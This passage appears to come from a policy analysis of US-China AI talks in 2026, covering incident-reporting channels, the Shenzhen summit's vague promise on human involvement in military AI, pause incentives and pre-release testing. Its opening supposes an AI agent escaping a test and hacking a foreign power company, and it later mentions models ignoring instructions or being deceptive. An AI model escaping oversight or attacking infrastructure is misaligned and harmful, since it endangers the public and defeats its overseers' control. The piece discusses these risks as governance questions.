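The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation from Washington could calm them, but they would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack might offer the same excuse.

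A serious accident report could also change how dangerous Chinese leaders believe frontier AI is, and in Gan's game that belief largely determines whether China would match an American pause. But a government that reports an accident reveals what its models can do and where its safeguards failed, and it may invite blame. Both governments therefore have reason to report late or leave out the most useful details.

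Berkowitz noted that neither government has explained which incidents it would report or what it would tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An equivalent rule for AI is harder to write because a model that ignores an instruction during a test might be harmless or might be the first sign of something much worse.

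Some people on the Chinese side want clearer rules. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda after speaking to someone involved in the negotiations. The two governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a country that failed to do so. The account also wanted to place AI within broader exchanges that included more countries. Penalties for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the September texts, although a government would have to learn about a hidden incident before it could impose them.

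China has also cut off communication with the United States during disputes. It closed several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defense minister declined a call from the American secretary of defense after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments would most need the channel if an AI incident happened during a similar dispute, but that is also when China seems least likely to use it.

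It is not clear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the spokesperson, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Since then, neither government appears to have announced that it happened. Officials may have met privately, or they may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange.

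### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in three different ways in a television interview the day after the summit, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

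These promises differ greatly in practice. Suppose a commander sends out 500 drones with orders to find and destroy trucks. If a person must be involved in every decision, someone would have to take part in choosing each truck. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, the commander's order would be enough, and the drones could choose all the targets themselves. Bessent also did not define "involved", which could mean approving an attack or merely watching it on a screen.

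The weaker versions would require no obvious change in American policy. In February 2026 the Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a company setting the limits. The American military could probably keep all its current programs and still comply with the promise about major operations.

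China's public account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI "under human control". He had used almost the same words in Washington in September. Xi may have accepted something more specific in private. Or Bessent may have read a specific military promise into Xi's general phrase, much as the White House announced an agreed name that China did not use.

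This uncertainty makes the Shenzhen understanding weaker than the Lima statement, in which both governments published the same commitment. A Chinese officer who wanted to limit an autonomous weapon could cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but has no Chinese text from Shenzhen to cite on drones. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Even with a clear text, outsiders could rarely tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target.

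### Does either government want to slow down?

Neither government has proposed slowing AI development. At the September summit Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He softened a little in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

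Taken literally, that condition allows both a reciprocal limit, which would not put the United States behind at all if China complied, and a short American slowdown, which would not put it far behind given its lead of around six months. But Trump has not offered either one, and Bessent has set a stricter condition. He said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A limit that let China catch up would not meet that condition, even though it would meet Trump's.

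Chinese leaders talk more readily about losing control of AI, but they want to manage the technology while continuing to develop it. After the Washington summit, the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). It has also rejected proposals that would preserve the American lead, so it would refuse the kind of limit that Bessent could most easily accept.

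Testing before release is less contentious. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent expects the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

Both governments already intervene in the release of AI models. China has required companies to register public chatbots since 2023, partly to control what the chatbots say about politics, and American officials delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 this summer. If both countries required the same safety tests, their companies might release models a few weeks later. This shared requirement would be the first limit on frontier AI to bind both countries, but it would not cover models that companies kept for their own use. So far the two sides have discussed only comparing methods.

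### How much the talks are worth

Analysts at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, see the talks as a first step toward pacing AI development. The nuclear test ban is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on 20 June 1963 to set up a hotline, five weeks before their negotiators initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. But they had already been negotiating a test ban for almost five years and could detect atmospheric explosions from abroad. The United States and China have not begun to negotiate a limit on AI training and could not yet verify one.

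Researchers at the Brookings Institution expect the talks to be useful only for narrow technical risks. Their view fits the record better, because incidents and testing methods are the only subjects on which the two governments have found much to discuss. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is similarly cautious in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

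Narrow cooperation can still be very useful. If Chinese laboratories learned better ways to detect a deceptive or dangerous model, they could make their own models safer without slowing down.

Some at the Council on Foreign Relations think Beijing will exploit the channel. Chinese officials could ask for technical details in the name of safety, or offer to continue the talks in return for weaker chip controls. In Geneva they used a meeting about AI risk to complain about those controls, and China has repeatedly suspended other talks to punish the United States.

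The danger seems manageable for now, because American officials decide what to share and have not slowed anything in exchange for the dialogue. The United States also tightened its chip rules the week of the Shenzhen summit, so the talks had evidently not brought China much relief. The risk would grow if Washington began to hold back American AI to keep the talks going, or if American experts described the weaknesses of particular models instead of general ways to test them.

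Brookings' view is the best supported of the three so far. Trump and Xi can make the more hopeful view more plausible when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations. If the plan listed incidents that each side must report, or included a Chinese text of the promise on military decisions, both governments would have put a second limit in writing.
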